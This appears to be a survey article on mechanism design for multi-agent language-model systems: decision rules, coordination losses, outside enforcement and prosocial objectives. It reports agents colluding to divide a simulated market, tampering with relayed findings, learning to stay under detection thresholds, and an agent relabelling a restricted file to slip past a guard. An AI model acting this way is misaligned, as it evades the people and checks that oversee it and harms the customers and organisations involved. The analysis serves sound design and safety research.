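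This problem needs no incentive condition because the best set of strategies is always an equilibrium. Each agent's payoff is the team's payoff, so if an agent could gain by departing from that set, the team would gain too, and the set would not have been the best.

Finding that plan is still difficult. Suppose the first investigator's logs point to the true fault 90% of the time and the other two investigators' logs 60% of the time, independently. If all three vote for the fault their own logs point to, the majority is right 79.2% of the time. If the first investigator decides alone, the group is right 90% of the time, and no way of combining the three sets of logs does better. Yet majority voting is also an equilibrium, since no investigator can improve the result by changing only its own votes. Rewards for honest votes would leave the group at 79.2% because the votes are already honest,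 so the designer has to change the decision rule.

Individual rewards could even harm a team by giving agents a reason to withhold evidence. Under the market scoring rule, if an investigator shared its logs with an agent that spoke earlier, that agent could collect the reward for them. An investigator that aimed only for the right answer would not have this reason to withhold its logs.

In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out that computing the best strategies can be intractable even for problems with a fixed number of steps. They also doubt that agents always know their own types. An agent with a long contract in its context may not have noticed the decisive clause. A reward for honesty can't make the agent report a fact it has overlooked, though a reward for accuracy might make it read more carefully.

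### Losses among agents with one goal

Park and colleagues measured how much groups lose in this way. They built decision problems from legal, financial, medical and software documents, and identified a minimal set of facts that settles each one. In the first condition, one model received all the facts. In the second, each participant received one fact, and a coordinator questioned participants one at a time before deciding. In the third, participants received source material and had to find the facts themselves. For example, one problem is to calculate a payroll tax bill. A participant in the second condition is told that a worker named George received $5,012, while a participant in the third gets an excerpt that contains this payment.

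Across eight models and 12 collections of documents, dividing the facts among participants lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points. Requiring participants to find the facts lowered it by another 19.9 points. All participants shared the same payoff. The first figure includes the effects of every difference between one model and a group, such as the coordinator's skill at asking questions, so it doesn't measure only lost messages.

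In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with two copies of the same model. Each copy saw part of a problem that the model could usually solve when it saw the whole, and the two exchanged messages until one proposed an answer. The researchers tested 11 models on 32 tasks, running each combination 50 times. They let the model revise its answer once when it worked alone, so that the pair's advantage of several passes wouldn't distort the comparison.

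For every model, the loss was greatest on spatial tasks such as finding a path, smaller on questions about relations, and smallest on constraint puzzles. The weakest models lost roughly half of their single-agent score, and stronger models lost less, though even the best lost some. In the failed conversations, agents stated facts that neither had been given, did not ask for information they lacked, answered without combining the two views, or accepted the partner's answer without recomputing it. Adding one instruction against each of these errors to the prompt, without changing the payoffs, recovered a substantial part of the loss.

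Agents often can't share everything they have, though doing so could avoid some of these losses. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) gives the example of coding agents that read different files because the whole repository won't fit in one context window. The designer then has to decide what a summary must keep. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (2026) connects Radner's theory to this problem and examines when a reviewer can check a plan from the agents' reports and when it should return to the source records.

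### Voting, consensus and judges

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven decision rules while keeping the models, personas and prompts the same. Three agents, all running on Llama 3 with either 8 billion or 70 billion parameters, discussed each question. Under the three consensus rules, each agent said whether it agreed with the previous message, and the discussion ended once a majority, two thirds or all of them agreed. Under the four voting rules, the agents talked for three rounds and then voted. Depending on the rule, each agent cast one vote, ranked the answers, divided up to 25 points among them, or approved as many as it liked.

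In his master's thesis, *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2024), Kaesberg also tested a judge, a fresh agent that reads the three final answers and writes its own. The thesis and the later paper share most of their data, so their results are not independent. The table gives average scores in percent, and the voting average excludes approval voting.

| Task | 8B: voting | 8B: consensus | 8B: judge | 70B: voting | 70B: consensus | 70B: judge |
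|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 51.7 | 54.0 | 53.7 | 73.8 | 72.7 | 72.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 31.1 | 36.0 | 33.5 | 54.6 | 57.2 | 58.0 |
| GPQA (expert science) | 29.7 | 31.0 | 27.6 | 44.6 | 45.2 | 42.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 56.7 | 43.6 | 57.2 | 69.9 | 56.4 | 65.7 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step questions) | 58.6 | 58.4 | 53.7 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 82.9 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.3 | 59.6 | 60.9 | 64.2 |
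| Advanced mathematics | 8.4 | 9.7 | 9.2 | 12.0 | 23.2 | 19.2 |

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge tasks and voting for reasoning tasks. With the 8B model, consensus led by an average of 2.8 points on knowledge tasks, and voting led by 13.2 on reasoning tasks. Two thirds of voting's lead came from the murder mysteries, where the 8B model often failed to follow the prompt under consensus. The 70B model didn't have this problem, and consensus scored slightly higher than voting on the murder mysteries. With the larger model, consensus led by only 0.7 points on knowledge tasks, and voting's lead on the three reasoning tasks fell to 4.4, nearly all of it from reading comprehension.

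Some questions in the reading task can't be answered from the text. Voting did better on the answerable questions and consensus did better on the unanswerable ones, apparently because under consensus several agents in a row have to accept a plausible but unsupported answer. Which rule does better overall therefore depends on how many of the questions are unanswerable.

The decision rule also changed how long the agents talked. Consensus took 1.42 rounds on average and voting took 3.38. In mathematics, the 70B model scored 26.7% alone, 23.2% with consensus, 19.2% with a judge and 12.0% with voting. The judge and the voters could decide only after three rounds of discussion, so the longer discussion may explain some of the drop in scores.

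Approval voting failed because the agents tended to approve nearly everything, which produced ties, a problem that a designer could easily miss. On MMLU, 59% of the 8B model's discussions went to the final round. With the larger model, approval voting scored 46.4% on StrategyQA, compared with 81.2% when each agent cast one vote.

*L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared one consensus rule with ranked voting on legal questions. The agents had to say whether a claim follows from an article of Japanese law. For example, the law lets an adult under guardianship buy daily necessities, so the claim that the guardian may cancel such a purchase is false. The table gives average accuracy over three years of questions.

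| Model | Best single-agent method | Consensus | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 90.0 | 88.6 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.5 | 88.5 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0 | 87.2 | 89.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.1 | 64.5 | 68.5 |

Consensus did better with the two larger models and voting with the two smaller ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that larger models can find the flaws in one another's arguments, whereas smaller ones adopt the first answer too readily. That may be true, but the two Qwen models in the middle rows are about equally accurate on their own and do better under opposite rules, so single-agent ability doesn't explain the difference. The test also had only 264 questions, and on Qwen3-8B consensus scored only about six questions lower than voting.

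Kaesberg and colleagues found a different pattern on their knowledge tasks, where consensus had a larger advantage with the small model than with the large one. So there is no good evidence for a general link between model size and the best decision rule. A designer would do better to try two or three decision rules on a sample of the actual task.

### Turn order and visibility

Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *MALLM*, describe the software behind the experiments of Kaesberg and colleagues. It lets a researcher change the personas, the style of reply, the discussion format or the decision rule separately, and its demonstration covers 144 combinations. There are four discussion formats:

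- In *memory*, every agent sees all the messages.
- In *relay*, each agent sees only the message before its own.
- In *report*, agents exchange messages only with a central agent.
- In *debate*, agents argue in pairs before they consult the central agent.

On StrategyQA, with Llama 3 70B and majority consensus, these formats scored 60.8%, 62.9%, 60.9% and 61.9%, respectively. Standard deviations over five runs ranged from 1.1 to 3.1 points, so the differences are too small to rank the formats. A single agent that reasoned step by step scored 56.9%. Kaesberg and colleagues report 78.2% for nominally the same model, method and dataset, which suggests that other details of the set-up matter far more than the choice among these four formats.

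The format had a clearer effect on speed. Agents that saw everything agreed after 1.75 turns on average, compared with 2.61 for agents in a relay. Quick agreement saves computation, but it may only mean that the agents copied the first answer.

Hiding messages early in a discussion made more difference. By default, the first agent proposed an answer and the others often only refined it. When Kaesberg and colleagues made every agent write its own answer first, accuracy on StrategyQA rose by an average of 3.3 points. In a stricter version, agents saw only the solutions from the previous round, and accuracy under the voting rules rose from 58.3% to 65.7%. Prompting agents to be more critical raised accuracy by only 1.1 points, and making them share their reasoning without their answers lowered it by 6.4. These results come from the 8B model, which had more room to improve.

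In this experiment, adding agents improved accuracy slightly and adding rounds reduced it slightly, although accuracy jumped again at the tenth round. Nguyen and colleagues found the same two trends with Qwen3-8B. Both trends are consistent with agents that start with some independent evidence and then lose it by copying one another.

The best speaking order also depends on how information is distributed among the participants. Park and colleagues found that groups did better on financial problems when everyone spoke in turn than when a coordinator chose the speakers, and the difference was larger when one participant held almost all the facts. The coordinator's questions had been too narrow, and broader questions reduced the difference. On tax problems, the group made better decisions when participants without a decisive fact stayed silent.

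They also trained models with a reward only for the quality of the final decision, not for individual messages. A coordinator and its participants learned a short routine for collecting all the relevant information. Training can thus improve a procedure that the designer wouldn't have known how to write.

### When a group beats one agent

In the experiments above, several agents often did no better than one. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, studied when a group is worthwhile. They tested nine models on six kinds of multi-step task that require tools. Each model worked alone or in one of four group structures, for 260 combinations in all. In an *independent* group, a program joined the agents' outputs without comparing them. A *centralised* group had an orchestrator that handed out work and checked it, a *decentralised* group let all the agents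 talk to each other, and a *hybrid* group combined the two. A group had the same total step limit as a single agent, so each member had fewer steps.

| Task | Single agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
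| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The percentages for groups are changes relative to the single agent. Groups did 0.3% worse than one agent on average across all tasks and structures, but the results vary so much that this average is not very informative.

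The two extremes show what makes a task suitable for a group. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulatory news, another company filings and a third the effects on operations, and an orchestrator could then combine their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting it. When a group did the same task, one agent looked up the recipe and another checked the inventory, but the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did necessary work.

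Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This is a rough guide at best, because the calculation uses an estimated effect of group size that isn't statistically distinguishable from zero, and their results include exceptions above and below that threshold. On office tasks, a decentralised group improved on a single agent that succeeded 62.9% of the time, and on command-line tasks, a centralised group did much worse than a single agent that succeeded 34.4% of the time.

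They also estimate, from the extra work in the agents' execution records, that independent groups amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised ones 4.4 times. But the groups' actual failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's, and error amplification had no significant effect on success once the analysis accounted for other features of coordination, such as efficiency. The increase in computation is easier to establish. Compared with the single agent, independent groups used 58% more computation, decentralised groups 263% more, centralised groups 285% more and hybrids 515% more.

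*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) explains such overhead with a theory computer scientists developed for networks of machines. Under *Amdahl's law*, if a fraction *p* of a job can run in parallel, *s* workers can finish it at most 1/[(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*] times as fast as one. With five workers, the limit is 3.6 times as fast for *p* = 0.9 but only 1.2 times for *p* = 0.2. The law leaves out the time workers spend coordinating, so real groups should do worse.

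To test this, the researchers gave groups of one to five agents coding projects with 20 parts each. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. In some runs the researchers assigned the parts in advance, and in others the agents chose their own parts and discussed who would do what.

With assigned parts, the median run was 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. When agents organised themselves, the median run was slower than a single agent, at 0.88 times its speed. They edited the same file at the same time, overwrote one another's work and started on functions that depended on code not yet written. The median number of failed tests was 19, compared with 4 under assigned parts. The agents had the same aims in both arrangements, so this is the clearest evidence here that a procedure can cause failures by itself. But the researchers already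 knew which parts depended on which, and an agent that had to work out the assignment for itself might divide the work less well.

Fixed assignments also had a disadvantage, because no other agent could take over when one was slow. The median wait for the slowest agent was 2.64 seconds per round instead of 1.42. Even with good assignments, dividing work that mostly had to happen in sequence used, on average, 5.83 times as many tokens to finish only 1.13 times as fast.

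The best group size depends on whether the designer wants to reduce token use per agent or in total. On application-development tasks, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. Total use kept rising as the group grew, so a developer who pays for every token may prefer a smaller group.

### When a shared goal is a reasonable assumption

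Team theory assumes that the members of a group share a payoff. Rauba and colleagues, who argue for treating agent systems as principal–agent problems, would say that a designer can't take this for granted. Yet their formal definition of a delegated system doesn't require the sub-agents to have different goals, so it fits a team equally well, and a designer has to look at the payoffs to know which theory applies.

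The assumption is reasonable when one developer controls all the agents and instructs them to pursue the same outcome, and when an agent's message affects what happens to that agent only through the group's result. A research assistant that sends three copies of itself to read different files usually meets these conditions, as do the coding groups of Mieczkowski and colleagues.

Using the same model is not enough to give agents a shared goal. The second investigator stops being a team member as soon as its prompt tells it to protect the database team. Competition for places led the agents of Zhou and colleagues to exaggerate their confidence, and a developer who ranks sub-agents by confidence, or keeps only those whose suggestions the group adopts, may create the same kind of contest without meaning to. An agent that belongs to another company, or reads text that an outsider can alter, also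 needs separate treatment.

Agents may share a goal that differs from the designer's. In some of Park and colleagues' tasks, a language model judges the final answer. If training rewarded a group for satisfying such a judge, all its members might learn to write answers that merely look convincing. They would work well as a team in Marschak and Radner's sense, and better communication among them would make the problem worse.

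It can also be unclear whether a failure comes from error or from a conflicting aim. When an agent accepts its partner's answer without checking, Sun and colleagues treat this as a skipped step. On the revealed-preference view of Bergemann and colleagues, an agent that reliably does this acts as if it gained from agreement. Which description the designer chooses matters less than how much work the fix takes. If one more sentence in the prompt makes the agent check, the designer has little reason to build a payment scheme.

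Two simple tests can help show whether a group's problem lies in how it handles information or in its incentives. The designer can first give all the information to one agent. If that agent succeeds where the group fails, as in the experiments of Park and colleagues and of Sun and colleagues, the group is probably losing information or handling it badly. The designer can then leave the logs unchanged and vary only what an agent stands to gain. An investigator that reports 0.4 whichever team its prompt favours can be treated as sharing the group's goal. If it reports 0 when the prompt favours the database team, a better turn order won't make its report honest.

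## The case for enforcing rules from outside the agents

Scoring rules and voting procedures need a reliable operator. In a textbook auction, bidders send their bids to an auctioneer who reads them all and calculates the price correctly. In a group of language-model agents, the participants often do these jobs themselves. One agent summarises what the others found, another passes the summary on, and a third announces the result. An agent that wants a particular outcome can tamper with another agent's findings while reporting its own honestly. Researchers who favour an institutional approach want a separate program to watch what the agents do and to block or punish violations, whatever the agents' aims.

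### When the participants run the mechanism

In the second-price auction with values of 10, 7 and 4, suppose the bidder who values the item at 10 relays the other two bids to the auctioneer. Bidding honestly is still her best choice, but she can also withhold the bid of 7, so that she pays 4 instead of 7 and gains 6 instead of 3. If she also calculates the price, she can announce any price she likes.

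*Specification Faithfulness in Networks with Rational Nodes* (Shneidman and Parkes, 2004) studies this problem in computer networks. It calls a system *faithful* if no participant gains by misreporting its own information (*incentive-compatibility*), changing or dropping the messages it relays (*communication-compatibility*), or departing from the computation it has to perform (*algorithm-compatibility*). *Faithfulness in Internet Algorithms* (Shneidman, Parkes and Massoulié, 2004) explains informally that the designer of such a system can give participants the source code, invite them to change it, and prove that they can do no better than to run it unchanged.

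Many real systems fall short of this. *Rationally Motivated Failure in Distributed Systems* (Shneidman, 2008) describes how a computer downloading a file can acknowledge packets of data before the sender has sent them, which makes the sender transmit faster than is fair to other users. Such tricks each required changing between 11 and 45 lines of code. In SETI@home, where volunteers' computers process data to help search for extraterrestrial life, some users uploaded junk labelled as finished work to climb a leaderboard.

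Most people never modify their software, because they don't know they can or don't think it's worth the trouble. A language-model agent faces neither obstacle, because it writes every summary from scratch and can leave out a line with no extra effort.

In most debate designs, a program copies the messages word for word and counts the votes, so only the honesty of the reports is in doubt. Using a summariser or a judge brings back the other two problems. Suppose the second agent, which wants the group to blame the network, summarises the reports. It can report its own 0.4 honestly but pass on the first agent's 0.9 as 0.6. The average then falls to 0.467 and B wins. A score on the second agent's own report can't deter this, however large its weight, and if A turns out to be the fault, the first agent loses part of its score for a number it never sent. The designer could have each agent send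 its report directly to the program that takes the average, or have two agents calculate the result separately and compare answers. Shneidman adds checker nodes to an internet routing protocol for a similar purpose.

### Rules with an "or else"

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, extend outside enforcement to agents' behaviour in general. They argue that training and prompts can't guarantee good conduct, because models may acquire goals their developers didn't intend and agents that behave well alone may collude when they interact. They conclude that designers should set consequences that make following the rules an agent's best option, whatever its goals.

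The political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom distinguish norms from rules. A *norm* states who must do what and when, and a *rule* also states the consequence of not doing it. "Investigators must attach the log lines behind their numbers" is a norm, and adding "or lose access to the logs for a day" makes it a rule. By this definition, most system prompts contain only norms.

The effect of a sanction is easy to calculate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two agents get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while an agent that defects alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting gains an agent 1 whatever the other does, so a sanction of 1.5 for every defection makes cooperation the better choice. If the enforcer catches only half of all defections, the sanction has to exceed 2. In general, the chance of detection times the sanction must exceed the gain from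 breaking the rule.

Pierucci and colleagues write that institutions make compliance a dominant strategy, but their general proof shows only that no agent gains by breaking the rules alone while the rest comply. Two agents that break them together might still gain more than the sanction takes away, and bad equilibria may remain alongside the good one.

The proposed institution is a *governance graph*. Its nodes are the standings an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended. Its arrows specify what evidence moves an agent from one standing to another, how long a penalty lasts and how the agent can return to good standing. A public, machine-readable file, the *manifest*, lists the rules. An *Oracle* compares records of the agents' actions with the manifest, and a *Controller* imposes the sanctions and logs them.

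Pierucci and colleagues expect the graph to be easier to verify than the agents themselves. Among 100 agents there are 4,950 pairs that might behave badly together, whereas a designer would have to check the graph only once. One check seems unlikely to be enough, because the sanctions must exceed what agents can gain by breaking the rules, and a new agent may bring new opportunities for gain.

### Collusion in a simulated market

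A companion paper by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), whose main title is also *Institutional AI*, tests the framework in a *Cournot market*, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. The experiment follows an earlier one by Lin and colleagues, in which there are two firms and two products, and each product's price is 100 minus half its total output. Each firm can make one product for 40 per unit and the other for 50, and the product that is cheaper to make is different for each firm.

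If each firm chooses its most profitable output given the other's, it makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other. Both products then sell at 63.3, and each firm earns 1,444 per round. If the firms divide the market, so that each makes only its lower-cost product, each sells 60 units at 70 and earns 1,800. The firms can arrive at this division without exchanging messages, and their customers pay the higher price.

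In the experiment, language models ran the firms to maximise profit. One condition had no rule against collusion. In another, the prompt banned collusion and market division. In the third, a rule-based Oracle checked for firms that changed output in parallel, kept their outputs of a product similar for several rounds, specialised heavily or dominated a product. Violators first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and finally a suspension. Firms could earn credits towards lighter penalties by competing again.

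Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues graded collusion on a scale from 0 to 4 by comparing specialisation and market concentration with their equilibrium levels. They ran each condition 90 times, across three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs.

| Outcome | No rule | Written ban | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
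| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Sanctions reduced collusion in all six pairings. The written ban had mixed effects. The average grade fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for two copies of Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for two copies of GPT-5 Mini.

With the payoffs in Lin and colleagues' version, each firm gains 356 per round by dividing the market. The lowest fine would take 630 of a firm's 1,800, so it would outweigh that gain if the chance of being fined were above about 56%. Stating the penalties wasn't enough to make the firms comply, and the Controller acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. In the solver–auditor game of Agarwal and colleagues, a harsher penalty led the auditor to check less often. The Oracle, by contrast, has no payoff of its own, so it has no incentive to relax when the firms behave well.

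The experiment leaves some doubt about how much the fines themselves achieved, because each firm in the sanctions condition also received a notice every round explaining what the Oracle was monitoring, where the firm stood and how it could recover. A condition with the notices but no fines would separate the two effects. The Oracle monitored the same features that determined the collusion grade, so firms may have learned to spread their output just enough to avoid a fine. Total profits fell by 16%, but part of that fall may be the fines being deducted from profits.

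### Where a written rule worked

In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) reports a quite different result for written rules. In the main experiment, a planning agent at one organisation held a restricted file and needed a specialist to complete a task. Using an outside specialist was worth 10 points, or 9 if the agent first got the required approval to send the file outside. Keeping the task inside the organisation was worth between 2 and 10 points. The experiment ran 384 episodes under each of six sets of rules.

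| Rules | Violations | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 332 |
| Brief written rule | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 365 |
| Detailed rule plus the file's original permission | 7 | 359 |
| Guard that checks the file's current label | 22 | 358 |
| Guard that checks the original permission | 0 | 367 |

A guard here is a program that blocks forbidden actions. The weaker guard failed only in scenarios where an ordinary change, such as relabelling the file, could make the file's current label permit sharing with outsiders. In one run, the planning agent saw that the policy blocked the outside route, relabelled the file and sent it. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of the 22 violations, and two of the four models never used the loophole. The detailed rule stated that relabelling doesn't lift a restriction, whereas the weaker guard's instructions told the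 agent the guard would check the visible policy. The comparison therefore doesn't show that writing a rule down is better than enforcing it with a program.

Both successful systems ended with no violations. Under the detailed rule, no agent attempted a forbidden action. Under the better guard, agents attempted forbidden actions in 51 episodes, but the guard blocked every attempt, and 44 of those episodes still ended with the task properly completed. The guard would protect better than the rule if the designer later switched to a less obedient model.

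A written rule worked here and failed in the Cournot market, perhaps because the planning agent had less to lose by complying. It could seek approval and give up only 1 point out of 10, while a firm that stopped colluding would lose about a fifth of its profit. The forbidden act here was also a single identifiable step, whereas collusion in the Cournot market was a pattern of output over many rounds. Only the planning agent made decisions in these episodes, so they can't show whether agents would follow a written rule when they gain by breaking it together.

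A rule can also influence agents through the information it contains. In another of Abdullah X's experiments, four agents shared 100 units of computing capacity, and a program capped each request at 30. When agents that cared about total welfare and needed less than 30 could see the cap, they requested exactly 30 in 16 of 256 cases, compared with 2 when they couldn't see it. Adding an instruction to request only what the task needed reduced the number of such requests to zero.

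### Making cooperation pay

The sanctions in the Cournot experiment were meant to stop agents from cooperating against their customers. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, examined the reverse problem, where agents would all be better off if they cooperated but each gains by defecting. They tested six models in four games:

- In the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the payoffs are those given above.
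- In the *public goods game*, three agents get 1.5 each if all contribute to a common pot and 1 each if none does, and a lone free-rider gets 2.
- In the *trust game*, one agent decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the proceeds. Investing and sharing gives both 10, but the second agent gets 20 if it keeps everything.
- In the *traveller's dilemma*, two agents each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, plus $2 for the agent who named it and minus $2 for the other, so each wants to undercut the other slightly.

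With no mechanism, the recent models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned before answering. GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time in every game except public goods. The prompt told each model to maximise its own points, so the models that defected were also following instructions, and the result doesn't show what they would do under different ones.

Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms that don't change the agents' aims. Under *repetition*, the same agents meet again with probability 0.8 after each round. If each agent permanently stops cooperating once the other defects, constant cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma has an expected total payoff of 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10. Defecting from the start yields 3 in the first round and an expected 4 over the later rounds, for a total of 7. Under *reputation*, agents change partners but can see how each new partner behaved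 in the past.

Under *mediation*, an agent can let a mediator choose its action. The mediator might cooperate on behalf of both agents if both delegate, and defect on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. Delegating gives an agent 2 if the other delegates and 1 if the other defects. An agent that defects without delegating gets 1 either way. A *contract* changes the payoffs directly. If an agent that defects must pay the other 2, defecting alone gives 3 − 2 = 1, and cooperation is best whatever the other does. The agents themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and chose among them by approval voting.

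The scores below are averages over all four games, where 0 means universal defection and 1 means universal cooperation. The last column gives results for a simulated population in which models that earn more become more common.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners' histories | 0.227 | – |
| Reputation, with partners' own histories | 0.321 | – |
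| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

In theory, all of these mechanisms have an equilibrium in which agents cooperate, but also one in which everyone defects. The large differences must therefore come from how easily the models find and follow the cooperative one. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that a contract makes the new incentives explicit, whereas a reputation system requires an agent to interpret a history and guess what it predicts. Longer histories made cooperation less common, which fits this explanation. Tewolde also cautions that the experiment compared particular versions of each mechanism, so a reputation system with an agreed standard of good behaviour might do better.

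Selection raised the scores by removing models that used the mechanisms badly, not by improving any model. GPT-4o and the small Qwen model, for example, often failed to delegate even when delegating was in their interest. The middle column is the better guide for an open marketplace, where a designer can't remove the weaker models.

Contracts and mediators also need an enforcer. In these games, the software carried out every plan and transferred every payment, and the possible actions were few enough for a contract to cover. Two firms could also use these tools to form a cartel, for example by signing a contract to stay out of each other's market.

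### When a language model applies the rule

A program can average three probabilities or fine a firm for its output, but it can't judge a 500-word report, so designers often give that job to a language model. In the basic definition of a mechanism, messages are inputs to a fixed function that determines the outcome. But when a model reads the rule and the messages together, a persuasive message can also change how the model applies the rule.

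*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) describes a customer who wants to migrate a production system. Several agents submit plans, forecasts and claims about their skills. A single call to a language model could read these reports, choose a provider, later decide whether the work succeeded, and set the payment. A provider that defined success in terms it was sure to meet could then improve both its chance of being chosen and its final grade.

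Della Penna's remedy, *settlement factorization*, lets a report influence the decision but not the standard by which its author is paid. The system first turns each report into an official record of claims, forecasts and sources. It chooses a provider from all the records, then judges that provider's work by evidence the provider didn't write, such as hidden tests, execution logs, later audits or other agents' reports. Finally, it writes an explanation from the recorded decision. Separate calls for the decision and the evaluation aren't enough if the evaluation call reads the provider's own summary.

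A proper scoring rule can reward exaggeration when an agent's report influences the judge. Suppose an agent believes that a project has a 0.5 chance of success. Under a Brier score where higher is better, it expects 0.75 for reporting 0.5 and 0.71 for reporting 0.7. But if reporting 0.7 raises the chance that the judge will declare the project a success to 0.7, the expected score for the exaggeration is 0.79.

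Della Penna measures this influence by *leakage*, *ε*, the largest amount by which the probability of any verdict can differ from its probability under a reference procedure that ignores the agent's report. If payments vary by at most *L*, leakage can reduce the advantage of honesty by up to 2*Lε*. With *L* = 1 and *ε* = 0.05, the agent does best by being honest if honesty's advantage over any lie under the reference procedure is greater than 0.1 plus whatever the agent could gain from changing the decision itself.

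Larger payments don't solve this problem. In the fault example, a weight above 25 on the score outweighed the partisan's interest in blaming the network, but if an agent can steer its own evaluation, a larger payment also makes steering more profitable. The designer can instead use the reference procedure on randomly chosen reports. If honesty has an advantage of only 0.06 and the agent has no stake in the decision, using the reference procedure more than 40% of the time restores the incentive to be honest. The agent must have no influence over whether its report is chosen.

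Paying advisers according to the group's answer also gives them little incentive to be honest in large groups. Suppose 101 advisers are each right 60% of the time and the majority decides. One report changes the result only about 1% of the time, so lying barely affects an adviser's pay. If the designer instead pays each adviser 1 for matching the majority of the other 100, an honest report earns about 0.19 more on average than a false one. Della Penna notes that peer labels remain vulnerable to collusion and shared errors, and settlement factorization removes neither problem.

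### Hidden violations and untrustworthy enforcers

Outside enforcement is limited because an enforcer can punish only what it can detect. The Cournot firms' output was public, but a program can't detect when an investigator leaves out a decisive log line. Software can confirm that a probability lies between 0 and 1 or that an offer in a negotiation has the right form, but it can't confirm that an agent has disclosed everything it knows. To get full disclosure, a designer still needs an incentive for accuracy or somebody who reads the logs.

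Even visible behaviour can be ambiguous, because firms with different costs specialise somewhat when they compete honestly. A strict limit on specialisation would therefore punish innocent firms, while a loose one would let colluding firms stay just below it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accepted missing some early violations to avoid discouraging competition, and they acknowledge that firms may learn to exploit fixed thresholds.

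The enforcer must also be trustworthy, and the three requirements of Shneidman and Parkes apply to it as much as to the agents. Abdullah X's weaker guard worked as specified, but it relied on a label that the agent could change. Public rules and a permanent log let an outsider rerun a rule-based Oracle on the same records and check its verdict. This would expose favouritism and mistakes, but not false records or badly chosen rules. A language model in the Oracle's place could process more kinds of evidence, but the agents might persuade it to rule in their favour.

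How hard it is to find a trusted enforcer depends on who owns the agents. A company that runs all of them can usually run the enforcer too, since it has to trust its own software anyway. If the agents belong to rival companies, the owners must all agree on an enforcer and on who keeps the log and collects the fines.

Blocking an action works regardless of what the agents want, whereas punishing it works only if they change their behaviour in response. The designer should therefore block a forbidden step when a program can recognise it before it takes effect, as with the restricted file. Market division is harder to block because it becomes visible only over several rounds, and the first sanction in the Cournot experiment took effect in about the fifth. By then the enforcer can only penalise the firms and rely on the models to respond.

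## The case for building agents that care about others

Agents can let each other down without leaving evidence that an outside enforcer could act on. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that designers should change agents' objectives as well as the rules they face. They recommend *prosocial* agents, whose objectives give positive weight to others' payoffs.

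### Incomplete contracts

A *complete contract* specifies what each party must do, and what it receives, in every circumstance. Economists and legal scholars have recognised for decades that people can rarely write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, which doesn't cover a hurricane or rotten peas. Some gaps arise because nobody foresees the event, because an extra clause would cost more to write and enforce than it is worth, or because a court couldn't verify the facts. The parties may also leave a term open on purpose until they know more.

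In Huang and colleagues' main example, two firms use AI agents to build software together. Each agent can work hard, do the minimum or contribute nothing. A contract can forbid contributing nothing, but neither firm can prove how hard the other's agent worked. Suppose each agent that works hard adds 4 to each firm's payoff and costs its own firm 5. The table shows a firm's payoff.

| Its own agent | Other agent works hard | Other agent does the minimum |
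|---|---|---|
| Works hard | 3 | −1 |
| Does the minimum | 4 | 0 |

An agent gets its firm 1 more by doing the minimum, whatever the other agent does. So both agents do the minimum, and each firm gets 0 when it could have had 3. Both choices comply with the contract, so its penalties make no difference.

### A weight on total welfare

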